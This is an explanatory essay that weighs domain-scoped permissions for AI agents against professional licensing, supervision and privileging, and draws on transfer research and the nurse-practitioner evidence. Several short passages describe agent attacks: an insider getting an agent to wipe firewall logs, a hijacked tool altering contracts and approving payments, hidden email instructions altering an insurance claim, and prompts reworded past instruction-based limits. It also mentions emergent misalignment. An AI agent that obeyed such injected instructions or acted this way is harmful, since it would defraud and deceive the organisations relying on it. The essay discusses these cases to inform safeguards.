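# Should AI Agent Permissions Be Scoped by Domain, as Professional Practice Is?

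## What does it mean to limit an agent, or a professional, to a domain?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, changing records or placing orders, as well as producing text. Anyone who deploys one must decide its permissions, meaning what it may do, whether software, a contract or the law sets the limit. One model is professional licensing. A nurse, a pharmacist and a lawyer are each licensed for one field of work, and the law bars them from most other licensed work. Similarly, a domain-scoped permission would let an agent act on any matter within a named domain and on nothing outside it. A domain here means a field of work as professions and regulators divide it, such as medicine, pharmacy, law or accounting.

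Legislators and medical bodies have begun to design domain-limited licences for clinical AI, and engineers have proposed similar boundaries in software. But the professions formed around what one person can learn in some years of schooling, and AI models do not learn that way. It is therefore unclear whether a line between, say, pharmacy and accounting falls near where an agent's competence stops or its failures spread.

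### How the law limits a professional

A licence is the state's permission to practise an occupation that the law closes to everyone else. The acts it covers make up the holder's scope of practice. In the AMA's *Scope of Practice*, from the American Medical Association, the term means the activities that a licensed health professional may perform, which state statutes and the rules of licensing bodies increasingly determine. (The association is a party to the disputes over scope, but this definition is the ordinary one.)

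Professions' scopes of practice overlap. In *Changes in Healthcare Professions' Scope of Practice*, a guide from six US regulatory organisations for legislators, DeAngelis, Hatherill, Safriet and colleagues hold that no profession owns a skill, and that each profession is distinct because of its whole set of activities. They add that physicians' scope is "medicine", although no physician can perform every part of it. A scope of practice is therefore an outer limit on what a licence holder is allowed to do, and does not show that they can do everything within it.

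Supervision is the first of two other devices that work within that outer limit. Medical staff bylaws from the Department of Veterans Affairs (2024) allow advanced practice professionals, such as nurse anaesthetists, to prescribe within federal rules and the law of their licensing state, under an independent practitioner's supervision where the rules require it. Some US states give nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate clinical training, full practice authority, which is the legal power to diagnose, treat and prescribe without a physician's supervision. Two nurse practitioners in different states may therefore share a domain but differ in independence, with one prescribing alone and the other writing the same prescription for the same illness under a physician's supervision.

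The second device is privileging, by which a hospital decides what a particular practitioner may do there. UTMB's *Privileges Policy Term Definition*, from a Texas university hospital, bases the decision on an evaluation of the individual's credentials and performance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a hospital's medical staff must examine the credentials of each candidate for membership, and its bylaws must include criteria for deciding each practitioner's privileges.

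Privileging takes a lot of work. The VA OIG's *Comprehensive Healthcare Inspection Summary Report* (2022) describes the requirements in the US veterans' health system. Privileges must be specific, rest on the practitioner's own clinical competence and, under the rule then in force, lapse after two years at most. Newcomers must undergo a period of focused evaluation, and monitoring continues afterward. Inspectors reviewed 296 practitioner profiles at 36 facilities, and in 110 of them (37 percent) found no evidence that managers had set the criteria for the focused evaluation in advance. A licence is appealing partly because the state checks a person once, for a whole field, and employers can rely on the result.

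A cardiologist in such a hospital is thus licensed to practise all of medicine but has privileges for only a small part of it. Anyone who proposes to scope AI agents "as the professions do" has to say which of these layers they mean.

### How software limits an agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as a language model with tools, external data, memory and planning attached. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, so that an organisation can tell which agent did what. In security terms, this makes the agent a *principal*, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* as the entity that receives authorisations and is thus the unit of accountability.

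*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) distinguishes authentication, which confirms who an entity is, from authorisation, which determines what it may do and which resources it may use. An agent usually gets its authorisation by delegation from a person. OAuth, the common web standard for this, lets a user approve a token that an application can use to act for them within a stated *access scope*, without their password. The paper gives the example of an AI agent that books travel. A user could put card details and a budget in the agent's instructions, but would then depend on the model to respect the budget. The paper instead proposes that the booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit.

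Delegation gets harder when agents pass work to other agents. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat each delegation as a contract with conditions, such as an expiry time, and require the scope to narrow at every handover. One of their scopes would let an agent edit proposals but not budgets. Underneath lies a simple test. For a user or agent *u*, a relation *ℓ* such as "editor", and an object *o* such as a document, the system computes

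Check(*u*, *ℓ*, *o*) = true exactly when *u* ∈ Users(*o*, *ℓ*),

where Users(*o*, *ℓ*) is the set of those who stand in that relation to that object. The test has a place for the actor, the relation and the object, and none for the field of work. Before a computer can apply a permission for "pharmacy", somebody has to translate pharmacy into objects and relations.

HL7's *Scopes and Launch Context*, a since superseded draft of a standard for connecting apps to patient records, shows how health software can translate a domain into permissions. Each scope specifies a type of record and what the app may do with it: create, read, update, delete or search. An app that needs to add blood-pressure readings for a patient requests `patient/Observation.c`, the right to create observations. HL7 acknowledges that this is broader than the goal, since the app can also add other kinds of observation. The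 draft also allows narrower limits by category, such as laboratory results only.

Security engineers would limit such grants by the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its current task needs. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, would tie an agent's credential to a single task, for example by letting it read three named database tables for ten minutes. This works best when someone can list in advance what the task needs. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, ask for public comment on how to set least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. According to NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the institute is still collecting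 replies.

"Domain" means different things in computer security and professional regulation. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as the set of objects that a principal can currently access directly. A security engineer who promises to keep an agent inside its domain may therefore mean a list of files, while a regulator means a field of practice such as pharmacy. Domain scoping, as a proposal modeled on the professions, uses the regulator's sense.

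### Five things a permission can limit

Licences, supervision, privileges and tokens restrict different things, and it helps to separate them.

| What the permission limits | A nurse practitioner | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Health care, not law | Pharmacy, not tax |
| Type of action | May prescribe, may not admit to hospital | May draft a payment, may not send it |
| Data and tools | Records of the clinic's own patients | One patient's readings, through one program |
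| Degree of autonomy | Alone, or under a physician | Alone, or after a person approves |
| Size of the stakes | Routine drugs, not the most dangerous ones | Payments below a fixed sum |

A domain fixes only the first row of the table. Two of the cyber agencies' hypothetical cases show why the other rows matter. In one, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Patching and log-keeping both belong to IT administration, so a domain limit would have allowed the request. A ban on deletion would have stopped the log cleanup, as would withholding write access to the logs. In the other case, a procurement agent has access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow, inherits that access, alters contracts and approves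 payments. A domain limit would have allowed these actions too, because they are all procurement work.

The remedies that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend are in the lower rows of the table. An agent's autonomy would widen in stages as operators gain experience with it. Several agents would have to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and high-stakes actions would also need a human's approval.

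A limit on subject matter could still prevent some harms that the other four limits cannot. An agent with no tools beyond a chat window and no access to anyone's records can wrongly tell a tenant that she has no defence against eviction. Its technical permissions are already minimal, so only the subject-matter limit in the table's first row could rule out this harm.

### One agent, three steps

Suppose a clinic runs an agent for patients with high blood pressure. A woman of 58 has taken the same daily tablet for three years, and her supply runs out on Friday. The agent reads her record, including her latest blood-pressure readings and kidney test, and sends a renewal to her pharmacy. It emails her that the tablets are ready and reminds her how to take them. Then it files a claim with her insurer, with codes for the drug and the diagnosis.

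Four of the five limits are easy to write down for this agent. It creates a prescription, sends a message and submits a claim. To do this, it needs her record, an email account and a connection to the insurer. The clinic can let it act alone or make it wait for a nurse. The stakes vary by step. A wrong dose could put her in hospital, a misdirected email exposes her diagnosis to a stranger, and a false claim costs somebody money and may bring an accusation of fraud.

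The subject matter is less obvious. The renewal could count as medicine, because a physician wrote the first prescription, or as nursing or pharmacy in places where nurses and pharmacists may prescribe. The email could count as clerical work, but it may no longer be clerical once the patient writes back that she has felt dizzy since Tuesday. The claim looks like billing, yet its diagnosis code is a clinical statement. A regulator who licenses the agent for "medicine" must either count all three steps as medicine or make the clinic obtain further permissions for the rest.

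Software can verify whom an agent represents without settling which domain its task belongs to. South and colleagues describe a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent that process a claim together, and they want each to prove whom it represents so that an impostor cannot submit false claims. That proof works whether the claim counts as medicine or accounting.

### How a language model is made

The decisions in this example come from a language model, which developers train in stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right continuation more likely. The text includes pharmacology, case law, recipes and computer code, and all of it shapes one network, which developers do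 not ordinarily divide into separate parts for subjects such as pharmacy and law.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to patients' questions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task without example answers to imitate, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Both methods change the same network that the model uses for every other subject, so training in one domain can improve or worsen performance in another. This effect is called *transfer*.

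A nurse's licence reflects training that covered nursing but not law, whereas a language model learns from material in many fields before anyone chooses a job for it. Its training also doesn't reliably teach it where its knowledge ends. The cyber agencies observe that developers typically train language models to produce text resembling what people rate highly, not to recognise when a question is beyond what the model knows. Scope of practice depends on that ability. DeAngelis and colleagues take it as a basic assumption that competent practitioners refer a patient onward when a case exceeds their competence.

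### What domain scoping assumes

Domain scoping makes sense for agents if three things are true, and observation can count against each of them.

The first assumption is that competence clusters by domain. A regulator can test an agent on only a sample of pharmacy tasks, so performance on the sample has to predict performance on the rest. If researchers score many models on many tasks, they can calculate *r*_in, the typical correlation between two tasks from the same domain, and *r*_out, the typical correlation between two tasks from different domains. Domain scoping requires *r*_in to be high, and clearly higher than *r*_out. If *r*_in is low, models that pass the pharmacy examination might still do badly at dose arithmetic. If *r*_out is almost as high as *r*_in, a law examination would predict pharmacy skill about as well as a pharmacy examination does. Statisticians would call this second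 pattern a strong *general factor*, a single dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models' scores across many tests.

An agent's competence might also divide along lines that no profession uses, such as the type of data it can process within a single domain. South and colleagues imagine a physician's diagnostic agent that can process text but not video. It therefore makes a recommendation without considering a specialist's recorded assessment, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat.

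Domain scoping also assumes that failures stay inside the domain. If an agent licensed for pharmacy goes wrong, the harm should be of a kind that a pharmacy regulator knows how to look for. This assumption fails when a fault that starts in one subject appears in others, as in *emergent misalignment*, where a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow subject behaves harmfully across many. Tools can also spread faults between domains. An email from outside the clinic might contain hidden instructions that lead the renewal agent to alter an insurance claim. Restricting the agent's access can prevent this, but it doesn't correct misalignment in the model's weights.

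The last assumption is that people and software can recognise and enforce the boundary. It would be doubtful if qualified people sorted the same requests into different domains, or if users could get a forbidden request through by rewording it. Engineers can check a database permission mechanically, but a limit such as "pharmacy only" is easiest to write as an instruction to the model. Silverlock writes that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary," and doubts that such instructions limit anything.

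## Why does the law bound professions by domain, and why are the boundaries disputed?

Legislators' case for giving each profession a closed field of work has four premises: clients cannot judge a practitioner's quality, training is long and comes in bundles, skill carries over poorly to distant fields, and the state can hold members of a named profession to account. Legislators made these assumptions about people long before anyone proposed them for software. Some sociologists and economists instead attribute the boundaries to competition between professions for work, in which a licence keeps competitors out.

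### The case for bounded practice

Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) that a patient consults a physician because the physician knows more, and so the patient knows too little to check the advice. The outcome is also a poor guide to the quality of the advice, since many people recover without treatment and some die despite good treatment.

George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how buyers' inability to judge quality can destroy a market. In a simplified version of his example, practitioners' quality *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each will work for any fee of at least *q*, and a client values the service at 1.5*q* but cannot observe *q*. At a fee *p*, only practitioners with *q* ≤ *p* offer their services, so their average quality is *p*/2. The client expects a service worth 0.75*p*, which is less than the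 fee, so no client will hire at any fee. If the state bars everyone whose quality is below *L*, the average rises to (*L* + *p*)/2, and the client will pay as long as 0.75(*L* + *p*) ≥ *p*, which simplifies to *p* ≤ 3*L*. When *L* is one third, clients will pay a fee of up to 1, which is enough for even the best practitioners to accept work.

The example supports some check on quality, though not necessarily a ban on everyone who fails it. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that the state could certify good practitioners and leave clients free to hire uncertified ones. Defenders of licensing reply that clients underestimate rare dangers and that bad practice also hurts people who never chose the practitioner, as when an untreated infection spreads.

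The first premise also doesn't imply that the state should license people by field, since it could examine them separately on every act they perform. The second premise is meant to rule that out. A medical student learns physiology, drug treatment and physical examination together over several years, and each subject makes the others easier to use. Examining every graduate on thousands of separate acts would also cost far more than granting one licence for all of them, and hospitals struggle even with privileging, in which they approve each clinician for specific procedures.

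The third premise, that skill in one domain transfers poorly to others, explains why the licence should have a limit. If a good pharmacist were likely to be good at drafting wills, the state would have little reason to forbid pharmacists from drafting them.

The fourth premise is that a profession can discipline practitioners after a mistake. It has a register, a code of conduct and a disciplinary body whose members know enough about the work to recognise bad practice. A nurse has a strong reason to be careful, because she would lose her living if she lost her registration.

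### How far does human skill carry over?

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth ran the classic experiments on transfer in 1901. They trained people to estimate the areas of small rectangles, then tested them on figures of other sizes and shapes. People improved much less on the new figures than on the ones they had practised. Thorndike concluded that practice helps with a second task only to the extent that the two tasks share specific elements.

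Chess offers a sharper test, because strong players seem to have exceptional memories. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon gave a master, a good amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at a position from a real game, then asked them to rebuild it. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage vanished, though later studies with more players found that masters keep a small edge on random boards. The master had learned thousands of familiar groupings of pieces, which are of little use outside normal chess. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon found something similar in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980). After some 230 hours of practice, a student could repeat 79 random digits, up from seven, but still only about six letters.

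Psychologists distinguish near transfer, where practising one task improves performance on similar tasks, from far transfer, where it improves performance on very different ones. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli, Tatlidil and colleagues, 2019) combined existing meta-analyses of training in working memory, chess, music and video games. Working-memory training improved performance on similar memory tasks. All the programmes had at most a small effect on distant abilities such as reasoning, and that effect fell to zero once the researchers corrected for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

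These programmes mostly last weeks or months, so they are an imperfect guide to professional education, which takes years. Long schooling seems to have some general benefit. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018) that each extra year raises IQ by one to five points. But a lawyer whose IQ rises by a few points still won't know which drugs interact, so the premise still holds for distant fields.

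Skill also transfers poorly within a profession. In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka watched experienced physicians work through simulated cases. A physician's performance on one case was a weak predictor of performance on the next, apparently because diagnosis depends so much on knowledge of the particular disease. In the terms used earlier, *r*_in is low for physicians. Poor transfer justifies keeping pharmacists out of law, but it also counts against licensing a physician for all of medicine and in favour of the narrower privileges that hospitals grant.

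### Professions as competitors

The sociologist Andrew Abbott gave the standard account of professional rivalry in *The System of Professions* (1988). He calls a profession's control over a kind of work its *jurisdiction*. To win jurisdiction, a profession claims the right to diagnose, reason about and treat a certain kind of problem. It presses this claim with legislators, the public and colleagues at work. When one profession gains jurisdiction, a neighbouring profession usually loses some. Abbott describes how neurologists, psychiatrists and clergy competed over people's personal troubles, which did not naturally belong to any profession.

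Abbott also noticed that boundaries blur in busy workplaces. Subordinates learn much of their superiors' work on the job, and overworked superiors let them do it, while the law still describes a clear division of labour. In *Closing the Gap in "Can vs. May"* (2019), Alex Adams, a state official in Idaho, observes that politics determines scope of practice in health care, while ability varies from one practitioner to the next.

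Competition over jurisdiction can raise prices if the winning profession can restrict supply. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger surveyed American workers for *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013). About 29 percent needed a government licence for their job, and they earned roughly 18 percent more than comparable workers without one. Some of that gap may arise because more able people choose licensed occupations. Changes in the law give better evidence. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), Kleiner, Allison Marier, Kyoung Won Park and Coady Wing compared US states as they changed their rules for nurse practitioners. Where only physicians could prescribe controlled drugs, nurse practitioners earned less, physicians earned more, and a routine check-up for a child cost 3 to 16 percent more.

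A higher price might be worth paying if it buys better care, which can be judged by comparing patients' outcomes under the two regimes. But Hayne Leland showed in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) why the price can be too high even when the market needs a minimum standard. A profession that sets its own standard will tend to set it higher than clients would want, because its members gain from every competitor they exclude.

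The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, applied this reasoning to nurses in a 2014 staff paper, *Policy Perspectives*. Its staff warned legislators that even well-meant limits on advanced practice nurses can deprive patients of the benefits of competition. According to the Credentialing Resource Center's *FTC weighs in on regulation of APNs*, they objected in particular to rules that require a physician's supervision, because these let one profession control another's access to the market. Staff later told West Virginia's legislature that any such rule should be narrowly tailored to "well-founded patient safety concerns". In *FTC releases policy paper on APRNs* (2014), the American Society of Anesthesiologists, a physicians' group, called the agency's involvement in state legislation a growing concern.

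The clearest example of professional self-interest comes from dentistry. A US Supreme Court opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, describes how North Carolina's dentists started whitening teeth in the 1990s and earned substantial fees from it. By 2003 non-dentists were charging less for the same service, some of them at kiosks in shopping malls. Dentists complained to the state dental board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. By law, six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. The board's chief operations officer spoke of "going forth to do battle". From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the non-dentists to stop, and they left the market. Many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry is a crime, although the state's statute did not mention teeth whitening.

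The board defended itself on grounds of safety. The FTC rejected that defence, citing ample evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe, and ruled unanimously against the board in *Opinion of the Commission*, written by Commissioner Rosch. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2015 by six votes to three.

The Court ruled on whether the board was immune from federal competition law, not on who should whiten teeth. States normally have that immunity, and the board claimed it as a state agency. The majority held that when people active in a market control the board that regulates it, the board is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto them, and not compete in the market itself. Justice Alito, in dissent, predicted far-reaching effects, according to AP's *Unfair to limit teeth bleaching providers*.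 Before the ruling, the North Carolina State Bar had told the Court that a decision for the FTC could weaken the bar's own power over unlicensed legal practice, according to the ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners, allows antitrust action against dentistry board*.

### Physician associates in England

Most boundary disputes are less one-sided than the dental case. Physician associates in Britain's National Health Service examine, diagnose and treat patients under a doctor's supervision, after much shorter training than a doctor's. In 2023 the government planned to have 10,000 of them by 2037. Some hospitals were already using associates to fill gaps in doctors' rotas, as Abbott would have expected, and several patients had died after seeing one. The Health Secretary asked Gillian Leng, a physician and former head of the body that writes NHS clinical guidance, to investigate.

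Leng (2025), in *The Leng review*, found little good evidence on either side. She had two published studies of safety in general practice, both from before the pandemic. In one, reviewers judged associates' consultations appropriate more often than those of general practitioners. In the other, reviewers rated the associates' consultations lower in quality. A study in emergency departments found no difference in how many patients came back within a week, but it was too small to detect a change of less than 50 percent, so it could easily have missed a dangerous difference.

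The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, submitted nearly 600 comments, including about 100 reports of safety incidents that doctors had seen themselves. Most of these reports concerned wrong diagnoses. Leng's team read them all but could not verify any, and did not treat them as formal evidence. Leng still drew on them as part of the wider picture.

Leng also surveyed staff. Ninety-eight percent of associates in general practice thought it appropriate for associates to diagnose illness, compared with 29 percent of doctors who had worked with them. The gap was smaller for advice about healthy living, which 100 percent of the associates and 75 percent of the doctors thought appropriate. Leng supposed that the truth lay somewhere between the two views. That is plausible, but the survey can't establish where, because the people best placed to judge an associate's work also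 had jobs and training posts at stake.

Many doctors wanted a fixed national scope of practice for associates. Leng declined to propose one. Critics had told her that it would be unworkable and unenforceable, and that other health professions have nothing like it. She recommended template job descriptions for new associates, with further responsibilities as they gain credentials. Three of her other recommendations track the traditional premises closely:

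- Patients often took associates for doctors, so associates should become "physician assistants" and wear distinctive clothing and badges.
- A named doctor should be responsible for each assistant.
- Assistants should not see "undifferentiated" patients, meaning those whom no doctor has yet assessed, except under national protocols.

The last of these rests on the breadth of a doctor's training. The risk of missing a rare disease is highest when a patient first arrives with new symptoms, and Leng thought a doctor's experience of many specialties matters most then. The resulting boundary falls within medicine. An assistant may not take on a woman who arrives with new chest pain, but may help treat that pain once a doctor has assessed her.

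Ministers made the decision, and Streeting (2025), as Health Secretary, told Parliament on the day of publication that the government accepted all 18 of Leng's recommendations. Judges have so far left such decisions to ministers and regulators, whichever side brought the challenge. In September 2025 the High Court rejected a claim by a group of anaesthetists and the parents of a patient, Emily Chesterton, that the General Medical Council should have set limits on associates' practice. Healthcare Management's *High Court dismisses judicial review over regulation of PAs* reports that the judge accepted the council's reasoning that hard limits might stop associates from doing work they were competent to do. In July 2026 the associates' union also lost its case, in which it argued that the evidence was too weak to support Leng's changes. MacDonald (2026), in *Notification of the Judge's decision*,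 replied that Leng had recognised the weaknesses and exercised judgement, and that disagreement over how much weight to give the evidence is not a ground for judicial review.

The union renewed its application at a hearing in September. *High Court considers challenge to implementation of Leng Review* (Fitness to Practise News, 2026) reports that the judge reserved his decision. Leng has drafted the protocol for undifferentiated patients, which would let assistants see them within a team led by a senior doctor, provided that a doctor makes the final diagnosis. The BMA rejects even this, according to Pye's *BMA criticises proposals for PAs to see some undifferentiated patients* (2026).

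### Legal advice in New York

A limit on legal advice has to be a limit on subject matter, as with the tenant facing eviction. The Second Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, ruled on such a limit in *Upsolve v. James*. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers, including a Bronx pastor, to give free advice to people being sued by creditors. New York makes it a crime to practise law without a licence, and its definition of practising law includes such individual advice.

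Upsolve argued that New Yorkers needed its help. Many lose debt cases by default because they never respond. Law360's *2nd Circ. Allows NY AG To Curb Nonprofit's Debtor Coaching* notes that the state tried to simplify the process in 2015, and the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, supporting Upsolve, adds that people still need help with the resulting form and cannot find enough lawyers to give it. The volunteers would charge nothing, so they had no financial reason to mislead anyone. Upsolve also claimed that the ban violated its freedom of speech. The state relied mainly on the first premise of licensing, that people in legal trouble need protection from incompetent or unethical advisers, whom they cannot easily identify. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* observes that organisations representing poor consumers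 took opposite sides.

Upsolve sued in 2022 to establish that its programme was lawful before volunteers risked prosecution, so neither side had much evidence about results. The outcome therefore depended on what each side had to prove. A trial judge first barred the state from enforcing its law against Upsolve. In September 2025 the appeals court lifted that order. It reasoned that the law applies to advice given for a particular purpose, whatever the adviser says, and so must pass a less demanding test than a law that targets particular opinions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In March 2026 another trial judge dismissed the case. Bloomberg Law's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group's Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge held that the state has a substantial interest in preventing bad representation and had tailored its rules narrowly enough.

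Upsolve has appealed again, and the issue now is whether New York must produce evidence that such advice harms people. If so, many professional boundaries would be hard to defend, because legislators drew them without that kind of evidence. Otherwise, outsiders will find it very difficult to prove that a service is safe when the law forbids anyone to try it.

In September 2025 the High Court in England held that paralegals and trainee solicitors may not carry out the tasks involved in taking legal action, even when a qualified lawyer supervises them. The Court of Appeal reversed this in March 2026, so supervised staff may do the work again, according to The Independent's *What is the Mazur judgment?* (2026).

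### Which reasons depend on how people learn?

The premise that skills transfer poorly between domains depends most directly on the practitioner being human. Thorndike's trainees and Chase and Simon's chess master acquired skills that stayed close to what they had practised. That finding may not hold for language models, so researchers have to measure transfer in them separately.

The argument from bundles depends on human learning too, and on how much work it takes to examine people one at a time. A hospital has to assess each surgeon separately, but a developer that tests a model on a thousand separate acts learns about every identical copy of it, at least until the next update. Permissions narrower than a profession may therefore be practical for AI agents, even though they never were for people.

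When clients cannot judge the advice they receive, there is reason for caution about any practitioner. A patient who cannot judge a doctor's advice, for example, cannot judge an AI model's either. This justifies a check on quality, but it does not establish whether the check should apply to a profession, a task or a kind of patient.

Accountability also matters whether a person or an AI does the work, but the usual sanction, loss of livelihood, only works on people. For a model, the penalty has to fall on its developer, the organisation that deploys it or a supervisor like Leng's named doctor. Domains are still somewhat useful here because a regulator needs expertise to recognise a bad prescription or a bad contract.

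The rival account also applies to any competitor. North Carolina's dentists would have had the same reason to complain if software had undercut their prices. When a professional body proposes a boundary for AI agents, legislators can apply the FTC staff's test and ask what harm to patients or clients the boundary would prevent, and what evidence there is of that harm.

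## What happened when nurses gained authority to practise without physicians?

In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the largest integrated health system in the United States, gave its nurse practitioners full practice authority, even in states whose laws required supervision. Nurse practitioners train for about half as long as physicians and earn about half as much, so researchers could use the change to study how the longer training affects patients.

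Studies of these reforms address two questions that people on both sides of the dispute tend to confuse. The first is how patients fare when they see a nurse practitioner instead of a physician. The second is how a whole population fares when the law lets nurse practitioners practise without physicians, which may also bring more of them into practice. Even if nurse practitioners did slightly worse than physicians with the same patients, the population could still gain, because some people would otherwise have seen nobody.

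### An experiment made by the duty roster

The best evidence on the first question comes from emergency departments. In *The Productivity of Professions*, Chan and Chen (2022) studied 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 Veterans Health Administration (VHA) emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020. The patients were treated by 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 physicians. The final version of the paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2026.

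Ideally, a coin toss would decide who treats each patient. Chan and Chen used the duty roster instead. Departments set their rosters months ahead, so the number of nurse practitioners at work on a given Tuesday should have nothing to do with who falls ill that day. They compared patients who came to the same department at similar times (matching on the year, the month, the day of the week and the hour) but found different numbers of nurse practitioners on duty. Economists call the roster an *instrumental variable*: it changes who treats the patient and, if the method is sound, affects the patient in no other way. The effect of seeing a nurse practitioner is then

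effect = (change in the outcome per extra nurse on duty) ÷ (change in the chance of seeing a nurse per extra nurse on duty).

With one more nurse practitioner on duty, the share of all patients who had a preventable hospitalisation in the next 30 days rose by 0.047 percentage points. These are hospital stays for conditions that timely care can usually keep under control, such as diabetes or asthma. The extra nurse raised a patient's chance of seeing a nurse instead of a physician by only 18.6 percentage points, so the whole rise must come from that fraction of patients. Dividing 0.047 by 0.186 gives a rise in risk of about 0.25 percentage points for those patients, which is 20 percent of the average rate of 1.23 percent.

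The same method shows that nurse practitioners kept patients about 18 minutes (11 percent) longer and raised the cost of the visit by $66 (7 percent). It shows no significant effect on deaths within 30 days.

The standard error on preventable hospitalisations implies a 95 percent range from about 1 to 39 percent, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is not. For deaths, the range runs from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a tenth, which is too wide to show that nurses and physicians are equally safe. In an earlier abstract of *The Productivity of Professions*, Chan and Chen wrote that nurse practitioners achieve "worse patient outcomes". Their current abstract mentions only the preventable hospitalisations, which fits the evidence better.

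Chan and Chen found little sign that the roster affected patients in some other way. Patients were about as old and as ill on days with many nurse practitioners as on days with few, and the physicians on duty were similar too. Nurses might have slowed the physicians down by asking for help, so Chan and Chen examined patients who arrived between 5 and 8 a.m., before the nurses' shifts usually began, but whose visits continued into those shifts. These patients did no worse on days when nurses came in. The estimates apply only to patients whom either profession might have treated, who are healthier than average, and not to those whom a department would always send to a physician.

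The nurses' decisions suggest that they were less certain of their diagnoses. They asked for specialists' opinions 11 percent more often and ordered more X-rays. They prescribed opioids 20 percent less often and antibiotics for common infections about 6 percent more often, though chance could explain the antibiotic result. A careful but less certain clinician would do the same, since a needless opioid can start an addiction and an infection can become dangerous without a needed antibiotic. Among practitioners who had seen considerably more cases of a condition (one standard deviation more), the gap in length of stay was about half as large, but the gap in preventable hospitalisations did not shrink.

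### Why the raw figures favour the nurses

Anyone who simply compared the two groups' patients would have reached the opposite conclusion.

| Outcome | Nurses' patients | Physicians' patients | Nurses' effect, adjusted for patients' records | Nurses' effect, estimated from the roster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 120 minutes | 175 minutes | About 15% shorter | 11% longer |
| Cost of visit | $813 | $978 | About 10% lower | 7% higher |
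| Preventable hospitalisation | 0.75% | 1.39% | 0.07 points lower | 0.25 points higher |
| Death within 30 days | 0.63% | 1.44% | 0.21 points lower | No significant effect |

The nurses' patients did better because they were healthier to begin with. They were younger, had fewer chronic illnesses and had spent less time in hospital in the previous year. Staff sensibly sent the easier cases to the nurses.

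A made-up example shows how much differences in patient mix can distort a comparison. Suppose that 1 percent of a physician's simple patients and 4 percent of the complex ones return to hospital, and that a nurse's rates are 20 percent higher, at 1.2 and 4.8 percent. If 80 percent of the nurse's patients are simple but only 40 percent of the physician's are, the nurse's overall rate is 1.92 percent, almost a third lower than the physician's 2.8 percent, even though the nurse's rate is higher for both kinds of patient.

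The usual remedy is to adjust for the information in each patient's records. Chan and Chen had unusually detailed records, which covered 31 chronic conditions, vital signs, past hospital use and the diagnosis. Before any of these adjustments, the nurses' visits looked 30 percent cheaper than physicians' visits. After all of them, they still looked 10 percent cheaper, although the roster estimates show they were 7 percent more expensive. The staff who assign patients evidently notice things that aren't in the records. The roster estimates hardly changed under any of 256 combinations of these adjustments, as expected if the roster was unrelated to patients' health.

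The American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP) made this mistake in a background note that Nurse.org printed in *Working Paper Claims Nurse Practitioners Have Lower Productivity Than Physicians* (2023). The association called the paper's unadjusted figures "the real story", citing lower costs, fewer preventable hospitalisations and half the deaths (the second and third columns of the table). Patients also differ outside emergency care. Morgan, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Factors Associated With Having a Physician, Nurse Practitioner, or Physician Assistant*, examined the records of 374,223 veterans and found that physicians' patients in primary care were modestly more complex.

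Like the nurses, an AI agent will often be given the easier cases. If a clinic gives its prescription-renewal agent the straightforward requests and leaves the awkward ones to staff, it will record few errors by the agent, but that will be little evidence of how the agent would handle the rest. To compare the agent with a clinician, the clinic would have to assign some cases at random or use chance differences in timing, such as whether a request arrives while the agent is offline.

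### Are simple cases safe to hand over?

Chan and Chen found that nurse practitioners used about as much time and money as physicians on simple cases, but more on complex ones. Among the quarter of patients with the fewest chronic conditions, nurse practitioners' visits were 4 percent longer and cost 3 percent more than physicians' visits, though neither difference was significant. Among the quarter with the most chronic conditions, they were 28 percent longer and cost 12 percent more.

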